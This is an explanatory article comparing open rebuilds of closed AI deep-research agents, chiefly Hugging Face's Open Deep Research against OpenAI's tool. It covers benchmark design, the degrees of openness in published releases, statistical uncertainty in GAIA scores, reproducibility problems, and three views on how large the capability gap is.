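# Open rebuilds of closed deep-research tools and what they show about the capability gap

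## Deep-research tools and what it means to publish one

A deep-research tool is an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and can call on tools such as a search engine. It takes a question, plans a search, reads many sources over many steps and returns an answer or report with citations. The best-known example is ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which OpenAI launched on 2 February 2025. A run took 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Google, Perplexity and xAI offer similar products. All of these are closed, which means customers see the report and perhaps a summary of the steps, but not the model, its instructions or its training data.

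Since then universities, start-ups and large firms have published systems meant to do the same job. Some are rebuilds, which are independent systems made to match a closed one without access to its code, data or weights. Scores on BrowseComp, a widely used set of hard web-search questions, have climbed fast. In April 2025 even OpenAI's o1 model struggled to pass 10%. *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than ten models, closed and open together, had passed 50% by March 2026. Whether we can learn anything from such scores about how a closed tool works depends partly on what the publishers have released.

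### One run from question to answer

A sample question in *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, shows why a single search is often not enough. Two astronauts are visible in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, and one looks much smaller than the other. The task is to find which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding those who never flew, and how many minutes that was. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes. A tool has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut, look up the group, and collect and compare its members' flight times. Most of these steps depend on the one before, so the model cannot write all its queries in advance.

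Most deep-research tools use a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, issues an action such as a search query, receives an observation (the tool's output), and then writes the next thought. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the actions to three. "Search" returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, "open" fetches one page in full, and "find" locates an exact string on that page.

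A trajectory is the full record of a run, written as the sequence (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (r_T, a_T), where r is a thought, a is an action and o is an observation. The last action is the answer. At each step the model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far, rₜ, aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁), where H is the history and π is the model's policy. The model can therefore change course when a page contradicts an earlier guess, and the run ends when it stops calling tools. Older question sets typically need two to five rounds of retrieval, but many of the trajectories that Li and colleagues generated contain more than 100 tool calls.

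Runs of that length fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. To limit this, Alibaba's agent in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) can work from just the question, a running report that serves as memory, and the latest action and its result. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to sort the agent's findings into trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims, and to attach to each uncertain claim a page to visit or a query to rerun. A cruder method, "discard-all", clears the history and lets the agent keep searching. Xie and colleagues used it for their BrowseComp scores.

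Some tools divide the work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes a general design drawn from Anthropic's system and open projects. A master agent saves a plan and assigns tasks to sub-agents, which search separately and report back. A review agent then links the claims to their sources. A model can also add citations earlier in the process. The model in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) can think, call a tool, cite or answer at any step.

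### How the common benchmarks work

Xie and colleagues divide deep research into finding a specific fact, backing claims with citations and writing a coherent report. The benchmarks used most often in comparisons mainly test fact-finding, probably because a short answer is easy to check.

GAIA is the oldest of them. It has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty, which depend on how many steps and tools a person needed. Each has one correct answer, usually a number or a few words, and a program checks for a near-exact match. People got 92% right when the benchmark appeared, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 questions for a public leaderboard and released the rest, and many teams report scores on the released part only. (OpenAI blocked several websites during its own GAIA test because answers had leaked online.)

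BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions about obscure facts, with answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote the questions and that the makers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research could not solve them. When a later system beats OpenAI's tool on BrowseComp, it does so on questions that an early version of that tool had already failed. A language model grades each final answer by comparing it with the key.

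Scores from tests on the live web are not fully comparable, because search results differ between search engines and change over time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build it, the team had OpenAI's o3 model look for pages that support the known answer to each BrowseComp question. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence, and the team added misleading pages that a search on the same topic would turn up. The team kept 830 of the original questions and dropped the rest because o3 returned no usable evidence, a page would not download, or the annotators could not verify the chain of evidence. This selection favours questions with findable evidence, so BrowseComp-Plus may be somewhat easier than BrowseComp, and scores on the two are not interchangeable.

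*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, collects 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who were told to avoid anything a quick search could answer. About 24% are multiple choice and the rest need an exact short answer, which o3-mini compares with the key. The organisers hold back a private set of questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public one. A research tool's score reflects its knowledge and reasoning as well as whatever help it gets from the web. OpenAI's launch page described the exam as having over 3,000 questions, so OpenAI's first published score comes from a different version of the test.

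DeepResearch Bench is the main benchmark for full reports. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had domain experts write 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, across 22 fields, in proportions that follow a sample of real user queries. There is no answer key. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sets criteria for each task under four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability) and marks the report next to a reference report. The final score is

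S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference)),

so that 50 on a scale of 100 means parity with the reference. The formula squeezes scores together. If the reference earns 9 out of 10, a report that earns 8 scores 47 and one that earns 6 scores 40. In the first results Google's tool had 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and xAI's 40.2.

Google's tool also wrote the reference reports, and a Google model did the judging, so the first-place result calls for some caution. Du and colleagues checked the method against human experts on the 50 Chinese tasks and found a strong correlation. In a separate test, a model checks whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The order changes on that measure, with 90% of Perplexity's citations supported and 78% of OpenAI's. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objects that a score for the final report does not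 adequately reflect how well the agent searched and reasoned.

### What can account for a good score

At least five parts of a deep-research system can improve its results: the base model, any further training for research, the scaffold (the software that supplies prompts, memory and an order of steps), the search and browsing tools, and the budget for running it. A headline score combines their effects, but a few experiments change one part while keeping others roughly constant.

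A rebuild's score depends first on its base model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs of many models on GAIA's public questions in the same scaffold, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, an early rebuild of OpenAI's tool. GPT-5 scored 62.8%, Claude Opus 4 57.6% and o4-mini 55.8%. The scaffold matters too. In a second one, o4-mini scored 58.2% even though it ran at low reasoning effort instead of high, and the cost fell from $185 to $73.

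Further training usually uses one or both of two methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts what the demonstrator did next in recorded examples of good runs. This quickly produces stable behaviour, but a model that only imitates tends not to explore.

Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt tasks itself, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from comparing the response with a known answer or from a rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies.

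Training can have a large effect. Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that averaged 31.9 on four long-form benchmarks with their search tools. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.6.

Accuracy depends partly on search quality, which is easy to overlook because it sits outside the model. Chen and colleagues changed the retriever while keeping the models and documents the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of BrowseComp-Plus correctly with BM25, a classic keyword method, and 70.1% with a neural retriever, which matches meaning as well as words. It also used slightly fewer searches with the neural retriever. Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1% on the same swap.

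OpenAI found that its tool's pass rate on expert tasks rose as it allowed more tool calls. On GAIA, the tool scored 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% with the consensus of 64 attempts. Two systems with the same score may therefore have used very different amounts of compute to reach it.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept

OpenAI described how it built its tool on the launch page and in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document that followed on 25 February. The tool used an early version of o3, a reasoning model that was then unreleased. OpenAI had optimised this version for web browsing and data analysis, and trained it with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. The training was end to end, meaning that the model learned to plan and carry out the whole search, including when to backtrack, without engineers fixing the steps in advance.

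According to the system card, OpenAI built new browsing datasets to teach the model to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code in an isolated environment. Some tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with rubrics. A reasoning model graded both kinds. OpenAI also reused safety data from o1 and wrote new examples to make the model resist malicious instructions on web pages.

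A second model, o3-mini with a custom prompt, summarises the reasoning for the sidebar, so anyone who wants to learn from the tool by watching it sees a paraphrase and not the trajectory.

The card's account of data and training is three paragraphs long. OpenAI did not publish the browsing datasets or their size, the prompts, the tools' code or the weights. From the two documents, a competent team could learn what kind of training to try, but not which questions to train on. Open teams say good questions are the resource in short supply. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* calls collecting such data "extremely hard", and Du and colleagues, who built OpenSeeker, say the lack of it held back academic work for nearly a year.

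### Degrees of openness

Releases described as "open" let outsiders do very different things. They can be grouped into levels, each of which adds something to the ones below.

| Rung | What the publisher adds | What an outsider can then do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and code | Run the scaffold with a model of their choice | DeerFlow |
| 2 | Model weights | Run the trained agent itself, or train it further | Tongyi DeepResearch |
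| 3 | Training data | See what the agent learned from and train another model on it | OpenSeeker |
| 4 | Training code | Repeat the training | QUEST |
| 5 | Evaluation harness and logs | Check the scores under the original rules | DR Tulu |

DeerFlow has no model of its own, and Yu's survey lists it as model-agnostic. The same survey includes another code project, LangChain's open_deep_research. Tongyi DeepResearch is a trained model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. Its makers' claim to have open-sourced "complete solutions" seems overstated. Du and colleagues name it among the industrial systems whose training data remain undisclosed, and the comparison by Shao and colleagues doesn't mark its training code or training data as open.

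A university team built OpenSeeker and released all 11,700 training examples, with full trajectories as well as questions and answers. Xie and colleagues published QUEST's models, data and training scripts. Shao and colleagues made the most complete release of the three with DR Tulu, publishing data, code, models, a library for running the agent and an evaluation suite. The evaluation harness is the software and rules of a test, including the allowed tools and step limits, and logs record the test runs. Both matter because changing the tools alone can move a score by 14 points or more, as the retriever experiment shows.

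Releases do not always fit neatly on the ladder. Li and colleagues published the search environment in which they trained their agent, which has no rung of its own. The ladder also covers only a team's own work, which nearly always starts from someone else's model. DR Tulu and OpenSeeker both start from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open model releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. An agent's research training can therefore be fully open even when outsiders cannot inspect how its base model was trained.

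Outsiders also do different things with a release, and calling them all "reproducing" hides the differences. Re-running a published system means using its code or weights to answer the same questions and checking whether the reported number holds. Even this is hard on the live web, because pages and search rankings change. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in training by building an offline collection of about 15 million documents.

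Repeating a published method means running the training again, perhaps with new data or another base model, to learn whether the recipe works or one team got lucky. The compute required varies enormously. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model in about 8 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 chips, while the final reinforcement-learning run for DR Tulu took 27,000 GPU hours, or about ten weeks on the team's 16 chips.

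Rebuilding a closed system from outside is different because the builders have no weights to run and no recipe to follow. They can compare only outputs and scores, and a matching score shows that one method can reach it, though OpenAI may have used another. OpenAI also kept changing its tool, adding a lighter version based on o4-mini in April 2025, a visual browser through its agent mode in July, and connections to users' own apps and sources in February 2026. Du and colleagues had to record the dates on which they collected each commercial tool's reports for DeepResearch Bench, because the companies were not open about when they changed the products.

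## The first open rebuild of OpenAI's tool

On 4 February 2025, two days after OpenAI launched deep research, a team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, published an open rebuild called Open Deep Research. According to the team's announcement, *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), OpenAI had disclosed little about the framework that guided its model, so the team gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the results and publish its own framework. The rebuild answered 55% of GAIA's public questions correctly, compared with 67% for OpenAI's tool.

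People drew different lessons from this. Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*, wrote that the rebuild had already matched OpenAI's performance, but it scored 12 points lower. Tangermann, in *Researchers Replicate OpenAI's Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours*, saw the rebuild as a sign of how replaceable OpenAI's tools had become. The commenter swyx complained in a Hacker News thread, *Open Deep Research* (2025), that people who build open versions of products tend to overhype "superficial repros".

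### A manager that writes code

Open Deep Research consists of two agents. Shekhar Gulati's *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*, written when the code came out, explains how they work together. A manager agent receives the question, writes a plan and revisits it every four steps, with a limit of 12 steps. When it needs something from the web, it sends a search agent a request written as a full sentence rather than keywords. The search agent has up to 20 steps of its own to find the information, then returns a summary of its run.

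The manager acts by writing short Python programs, which the scaffold runs. Agents more commonly issue each action as JSON, a text format that here holds the name of one tool and its inputs. Hugging Face gives the example of four parallel streams of five actions each. In JSON that takes 20 records, each in its own step, while a program can do it all in one step. Every step is another call to the model, so fewer steps also cost less. Hugging Face cites research by Wang and colleagues in which code needed about 30% fewer steps than JSON. A program can also store an image as a variable and reuse it later, and language models have seen a lot of code in training.

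In the set-up Gulati ran, only the manager used code. The search agent still issued ordinary tool calls, so code helped with coordinating the work but not with browsing.

The team took its browser and file reader, with few changes, from Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent from Microsoft Research. The browser can search, open a page, scroll, find a string and look for an archived copy, but it gives the model only text, not a page's images or layout. The file reader turns several common formats into text.

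The model came from OpenAI. Aymeric Roucher, who led the work, told Ars Technica that the agent "worked well" with o1, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, as Tangermann reports. The rebuild therefore reached only the lowest level of openness, and a run with o1 sent every request to OpenAI's service. Users could substitute an open-weight model, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*. Roucher hoped that Open-R1, Hugging Face's open version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, would soon outperform o1.

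### The scores and the test of code against JSON

GAIA was a natural test for the team, which knew it well. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities with open-source AI* names Thomas Wolf, one of the benchmark's makers, as the team's leader. *OAgents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025), a later study by the phone maker OPPO, lists the GAIA scores by difficulty level.

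| System | All 165 questions | Level 1 (53) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.36% | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.60% |
| Open Deep Research | 55.15% | 67.92% | 53.49% | 34.62% |
| Magentic-One | 46.06% | 56.60% | 46.51% | 23.08% |

The rebuild came within 7 points of OpenAI's tool on the easiest questions and trailed by 13 to 16 points on the others.

Hugging Face attributes its lead over Magentic-One mostly to code. When the team switched the same set-up to JSON actions, the score fell from 55% to 33%. But Magentic-One scored 46% with the tools that Hugging Face had borrowed and, according to OPPO's list, the same model. If code explained the whole lead, the JSON version should have scored close to 46%. The team may have tuned its prompts for code in ways that suited JSON badly, or Magentic-One may have organised the work better in other ways. This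 scaffold worked much better with code, but code would probably add less than 22 points to another agent's score.

All these scores are now far below the best. By June 2026 an entry on GAIA's leaderboard had reached 93.36% on the hidden test questions.

### What the team thought OpenAI had built

In its announcement, Hugging Face described OpenAI's tool as a language model, selectable from OpenAI's current list (4o, o1, o3 and so on), plus an internal framework that guided the model's use of tools. If that was right, only the framework was missing, because strong models were already available. A good enough framework might then close the gap.

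But OpenAI had trained its version of o3 for this kind of task, so much of the search skill was in the model itself. Hugging Face's guess about the model was wrong even given what was public at the time, since the launch page mentioned the special version and Tom's Guide quoted the passage that same week. The guess was partly right about the framework, because OpenAI's model also relied on outside tools.

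One Hacker News commenter quoted TechCrunch's remark that all the rebuilds lacked o3, the "crucial component". Another, swyx, said the missing piece was long-range planning learned through reinforcement learning, which nobody, including DeepSeek, offered openly. According to swyx, OpenAI first builds a version of a product from prompts alone and then fine-tunes a model to improve on it. If so, Hugging Face had rebuilt something like the prompt-only version.

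The rebuild differed from OpenAI's tool in its model, training, browser and scaffold, so we can't tell from the 12-point gap how much each contributed.

The team's claims were more modest than those in some headlines. It called OpenAI's tool a "massive achievement" and said an open reproduction would take time. It thought full parity would require a browser like the one in Operator, an OpenAI agent that interacts with web pages much as a person does. On Hacker News, Aymeric Roucher wrote that the rebuild was "not a production app" and that its score was "not there yet". He named web browsing as the main thing to improve. Hugging Face planned to build agents that view the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, and advertised for a full-time engineer to help.

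OPPO's later experiments give Roucher's diagnosis some support. With GPT-4.1 as the model, replacing a text browser with a better page reader raised the GAIA score from 44% to 52%, though the gain came from cleaner text rather than vision.

The announcement also includes no test of long reports with citations, which users of OpenAI's tool often want, so how well the rebuild could write them was unknown.

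Several other open versions appeared during Hugging Face's sprint, according to its announcement, each using different libraries for browsing and for querying models. David Zhang published one called deep-research, and Jannik (2025), in *The Agent Deep Dive*, compared it with OpenAI's and Perplexity's products later that month. Google had launched a tool also called Deep Research in December 2024, but Gulati recalls no significant attempts to replicate it.

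### How much of the gap could be luck

Early coverage gave the rebuild a score of 54% on GAIA's public set, but Roucher insisted on 55%. Each question is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so the correction amounted to one or two questions.

With so few questions, chance can account for part of any gap. Suppose that each score comes from a single run and that each question is an independent draw. The standard error of the difference between two scores, p₁ and p₂, is then

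√( p₁(1 − p₁)/165 + p₂(1 − p₂)/165 ).

The standard error of the difference between 67.36% and 55.15% is 5.3 points, so the 95% range for the 12-point gap is about 2 to 23 points. OpenAI's tool was very probably better, but its lead could have been slight or very large. The same calculation for the rebuild's 9-point lead over Magentic-One gives a range of −2 to 20 points, so the rebuild may not have improved on the earlier open system at all. The drop from code to JSON has a range of about 12 to 33 points and is hard to explain as chance.

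The calculation probably overstates the uncertainty about the gap. OpenAI's figure must be an average over several runs, since a single run would score 67.27% with 111 correct answers or 67.88% with 112. An average varies less than a single run's score. Both systems also answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out. A proper paired test would use only the questions that exactly one system got right, but that requires question-by-question results from both, and OpenAI gave only averages.

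Hugging Face had spent its sprint improving the agent on the same public questions it used for the final score. That tends to inflate scores, so the gap with OpenAI's tool could well have been larger on new questions. OpenAI's score was also on the public questions, and Hugging Face remarked that nobody knew how the tool would do on the hidden ones.

It also helps to separate luck in the choice of questions from luck in the run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the second kind by giving agents the same GAIA questions up to 64 times. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

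ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance within a question, which reflects how often the agent gets the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. An ICC near 1 means the agent is consistent. GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.774 on Level 1. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.304 on Level 3, so about 70% of the variation in its results there came from inconsistency.

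*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that results were less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a more structured range of actions. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and consistency was hardest to achieve in their final results.

For n questions and T runs, the variance of an agent's average score is

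σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. GPT-5's score of 62.3% on Level 1 still had a 95% range of 53% to 72% after 64 runs, because Level 1 has only 53 questions.

We can use the second term to estimate how much luck in the run affected Hugging Face's score. Mustahsan and colleagues found an ICC of 0.62 for o4-mini deep research, OpenAI's lighter research model. If the rebuild was about as consistent, its score on the same 165 questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Two runs of an unchanged agent would then differ by less than 7 points about 95% of the time, so luck in the run is a poor explanation for a 12-point gap. OpenAI's tool almost certainly did better on these 165 questions, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether its lead would have been as large on other questions.

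### Running it again

In the first days, many outsiders could not get the rebuild to run, so they could not use the open code to check its score for themselves. Visitors to Hugging Face's online demo waited in queues of more than 100 people, some for about an hour, and then received an error. The model behind the demo could take in 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the agent had sent it 419,624 in one case and 709,582 in another. Other people tried to install the code on their own machines, ran into errors and asked for instructions.

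Gulati got the agent running after some repairs. The list of required packages left out smolagents, the Hugging Face library the agent runs on, and the agent needed a version that Hugging Face had not yet released. Gulati also had to install another package by hand and supply keys for three online services. Using o3-mini, the agent then correctly found the postcode where the fish species from *Finding Nemo* had turned up outside its native range. This took 2 minutes and 24 seconds and cost about 6 cents. Hugging Face later added set-up steps to the project's guide, *Open Deep Research*, which still lists the score as 55% against OpenAI's 67%.

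OPPO's team re-ran the whole public set in 2025 and got 49.70%, or 82 correct answers where Hugging Face had reported 91. It cites a LangChain project with almost the same name, but it labels the result "Smolagents", so it very likely ran Hugging Face's code. The team took the drop as evidence that open agents are hard to reproduce. By the estimate above, though, two runs of an identical agent could easily differ by 5 or 6 points. Seven of the nine lost answers were on Level 1, the easiest questions, and the Level 2 score did not change.

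Another OPPO result suggests that Hugging Face's 55.15%, reported after a day's work, was somewhat lucky. With o1, OPPO's own improved scaffold scored slightly lower, at 53.94%.

The stronger part of OPPO's case is about how teams report scores. Teams often don't say how many runs they made, how they handled errors or how they combined results. Some made several attempts at each question, merged them and reported the outcome as "pass@1", the score for a single attempt. OPPO lists the 58.18% score for OWL, another open agent, as pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. When OPPO re-ran OWL with one attempt per question, it scored 53.33%, slightly below Hugging Face's rebuild.

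Later papers then repeat such figures. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) compares its own agent's 64.24% with 58.18% for OWL and 55.15% for Open Deep Research, without noting that the OWL figure might rest on three attempts. OPPO's practice is also open to criticism. Its headline score of 73.93% is a pass@3 result, which its tables label clearly but set beside other systems' single-attempt scores. Its own single-attempt score was 66.67%. OPPO also let the agent try again whenever its answer was empty or "Unable to determine".

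Later re-runs with newer models had other problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Hugging Face's scaffold scored 32.7% with o3 but 55.8% with the smaller o4-mini. With Claude Opus 4.1 it scored 28.5%, about half its score with the previous version, Opus 4. Such gaps between closely related models look more like faults in the connection between model and scaffold than differences in ability, although that is a guess. The paper describes faults that could have this effect. For example, OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many scaffolds relied on, and the test records a wrong answer when an agent hits a provider's usage limit and fails silently.

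Model providers can also change what they serve without notice. Together AI, which sells access to open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs before and after the switch tested different models. Test software needs repairs too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of scaffolds, the evaluation framework needed a patch before Google's Gemini could combine its built-in search with other tools.

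Repeated runs would expose some of these faults, but they are expensive. One pass through the 165 questions with Claude Opus 4 in Hugging Face's scaffold cost $1,686, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team could afford only single runs for most of its tests. Princeton's page for the scaffold, *HF Open Deep Research*, lists 15 models, and none of their runs offered the best accuracy for its price.

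Still, outsiders could swap the rebuild's model and read the full record of a run, neither of which they could do with OpenAI's tool. Atla's *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, for instance, used the rebuild on GAIA to study where research agents go wrong.

OpenAI's product is hard to test from outside too. Mustahsan and colleagues ran o4-mini deep research on all 165 GAIA questions eight times and got an average of 40.0%, below the 67% OpenAI reported for the original tool. The lighter model may explain part of the difference. But the test also stopped any query that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, while a run of the original tool takes at least five minutes.

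## Three views of what open rebuilds show

People who look at the same open rebuilds disagree about how far ahead the closed tools are. Some think the lead is small, because outsiders can work out how the tools are built within days or months. Others think the lead comes from trained models, private data, search infrastructure and computing power, which a rebuilt scaffold does not reproduce. A third group doubts that public scores can settle the question. These views overlap, and some of the evidence supports more than one of them.

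### The case for a thin lead

In February 2025 Hugging Face pointed out that models do badly without an agent framework. GPT-4 alone answered fewer than 7% of GAIA's public questions, while OpenAI's tool answered 67%. In Hugging Face's own comparison of leading models, adding a simple framework raised scores by up to 60 points. By this reasoning, outsiders mainly lacked OpenAI's framework, and the one-day rebuild suggested that a small team could write one quickly.

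Others put it more bluntly. Tangermann wrote that competitors copy each advanced OpenAI release almost instantly, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Open Deep Research* said open source was "already at the finish line".

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's tool had a much stronger model as well as a scaffold. OpenAI's own launch page has better evidence, which is that the previous best GAIA score was 63.64%, or 105 of the 165 public questions. That is less than 4 points below the new tool's score, and a gap that small could easily be luck. So at least one earlier system had nearly matched OpenAI's tool on this test. That system probably wasn't open, because Hugging Face gave 46% as the best earlier result for an open framework. OpenAI blocked websites with leaked answers during its own test, but it did not say whether the earlier team had done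 the same.

By 2026 the argument had moved from scaffolds to training. Yu Su of Ohio State University, who helped build QUEST, said in June 2026 that small teams can train specialised models that come close to the frontier. That is easier than matching the best general model, because a specialised model only has to be good at one kind of work.

Xie and colleagues give some evidence that training data largely determine which kinds of task an agent does well. They trained one version of QUEST from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had used for Tongyi DeepResearch. Alibaba's agent, trained on questions with a single answer, scored higher on BrowseComp (43.4% to 37.0%). QUEST, also trained on tasks with many criteria, scored higher on Mind2Web 2, which tests answers backed by citations (28.6% to 16.7%), and on DeepResearch Bench (45.3 to 40.5). Language models wrote QUEST's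 training tasks, about 8,000 in all, without human annotators, so a university group could afford to choose its agent's strengths this way.

Mozilla makes the broadest claim. When it announced its report on open-source AI in July 2026, it put the gap between open models and the top closed ones at 3%. It also argued that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than changing the model. In the September edition, it wrote that open models had "caught up" on capability and price. One example it gave was Kimi K3, an open model that beat its closed rivals on BrowseComp and was made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

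These figures are for general models, not finished research tools, and Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of the head-to-head tests themselves. It also lists areas where closed models still lead. Anthropic's Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A tool that reads hundreds of pages for one report needs a similar skill, although good memory management can partly make up for a weakness in it.

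### The case for a lead in training and resources

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the deep research product at OpenAI, explained their approach in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, about three weeks after the product's launch. They said that what a searcher finds on one page changes what to look for next, so nobody can write out all the branches of a search beforehand. Fulford did not think anyone could write a program as flexible as what the model learns through training.

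Tobin had tried the alternative at a start-up, where the team built agents as a graph of operations. People fixed the overall order of steps, and language models made decisions at certain points. This approach produced prototypes quickly but broke down in real use, because the engineers could not foresee every situation and nobody had trained the models for the decisions they had to make. OpenAI instead trained one model on the whole task. When the hosts asked whether it still needed such a graph, Fulford replied, "It's all driven by the model itself."

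In this view, a rebuild needs three things besides code: a strong reasoning model, a way to train it on whole research tasks, and good tasks to train it on. Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the hidden keys to the project's success. OpenAI kept its browsing datasets private, and o3, which TechCrunch found missing from the rebuilds, was not yet publicly available, according to the early news item *Agents Go Deep*.

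Fulford and Tobin had a product to promote, and they reported no experiment that separated the effect of training from that of o3. Their criticism also applies more to a rigid graph than to Hugging Face's rebuild, in which the manager revised its own plan and the search agent chose its own searches.

Princeton's later run of o3 in Hugging Face's scaffold doesn't settle the point about the model either, because the run looks faulty and the public o3 was not the version OpenAI had trained for deep research.

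Tobin's summary of the method was also simple enough for others to follow: take a leading reasoning model, give it the tools people use, and optimise it directly for the result. If the optimisation is the important part, the argument is strong against rebuilds that consist only of a scaffold and much weaker against later ones such as QUEST, which included training a model.

Search access could be a more lasting advantage. One commenter in *Open Deep Research* worried that Cloudflare, which protects many websites from bots, and similar companies would let only a few chosen scrapers through, so that no one else could offer AI research services. A rebuild that gets fewer pages will do worse even with an identical model. The retriever experiment on BrowseComp-Plus showed how much search quality alone can matter.

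However, small teams can pay for some of this access. Xie and colleagues paid Serper for search results and Jina for page text. They stored both for reuse because live requests at the scale they needed would have been too slow and expensive.

Computing power matters in training and every time someone asks a question. OpenAI called its tool "very compute intensive" and at first offered it only to Pro subscribers, with a limit of 100 queries a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that token use explained about 80% of the performance differences in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic's multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

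That advantage comes more from budget than from secret knowledge, since anyone with enough money can buy tokens. But Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. This supports Fulford and Tobin's emphasis on the model, at least for those two models.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, also gives a longer estimate of how far open systems trail. One would expect such a lag if rebuilders have to wait for better models, data and hardware instead of just writing code.

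### The case against relying on scores

Both arguments so far rely on benchmark scores. A score can show that a rebuild has caught up only if the questions measure research ability, the test is hard enough to distinguish between good systems, and the rebuild and the closed tool run under similar conditions. Several papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent finds benchmark material on the web. They distinguish between finding a web address that belongs to the benchmark, finding the text of a question, and finding a question with its answer. Only the last consistently raised scores. The inflation was modest, at most about 4% on the benchmarks tested, all of which were medical.

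The harder problem is that outsiders cannot check open and commercial tools equally. An open agent's log records every query and page, so a critic can find leaked answers and discount them. Wang and colleagues got only the final answers, summaries and a list of visited pages from the commercial tools. OpenAI said it had blocked "several websites or URLs" for its GAIA test but did not name them, so rebuilders could not block the same ones.

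Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, that "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." People design a benchmark to separate the models of the day. Developers then improve their scores until nearly everyone does well, and interest moves elsewhere. A team that matches OpenAI's February 2025 GAIA score in late 2026 has caught up with an old result on a test where the leaders have little room left to improve.

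Cloutier and colleagues still measure the gap, using different benchmarks for each period, and find that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. They describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did and copy it. So the article also supports the thin-lead view, although a new lead opens at the start of each cycle.

As for test conditions, Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on Level 2 in one scaffold and 84% in another. Starace calls a comparison of two models in different scaffolds "close to uninterpretable". The weaker scaffold also had different web tools, so the 28-point gap does not come purely from how the scaffold organised the work. But in published comparisons, a rebuild and a closed tool usually differ in both their scaffolds and their web tools too.

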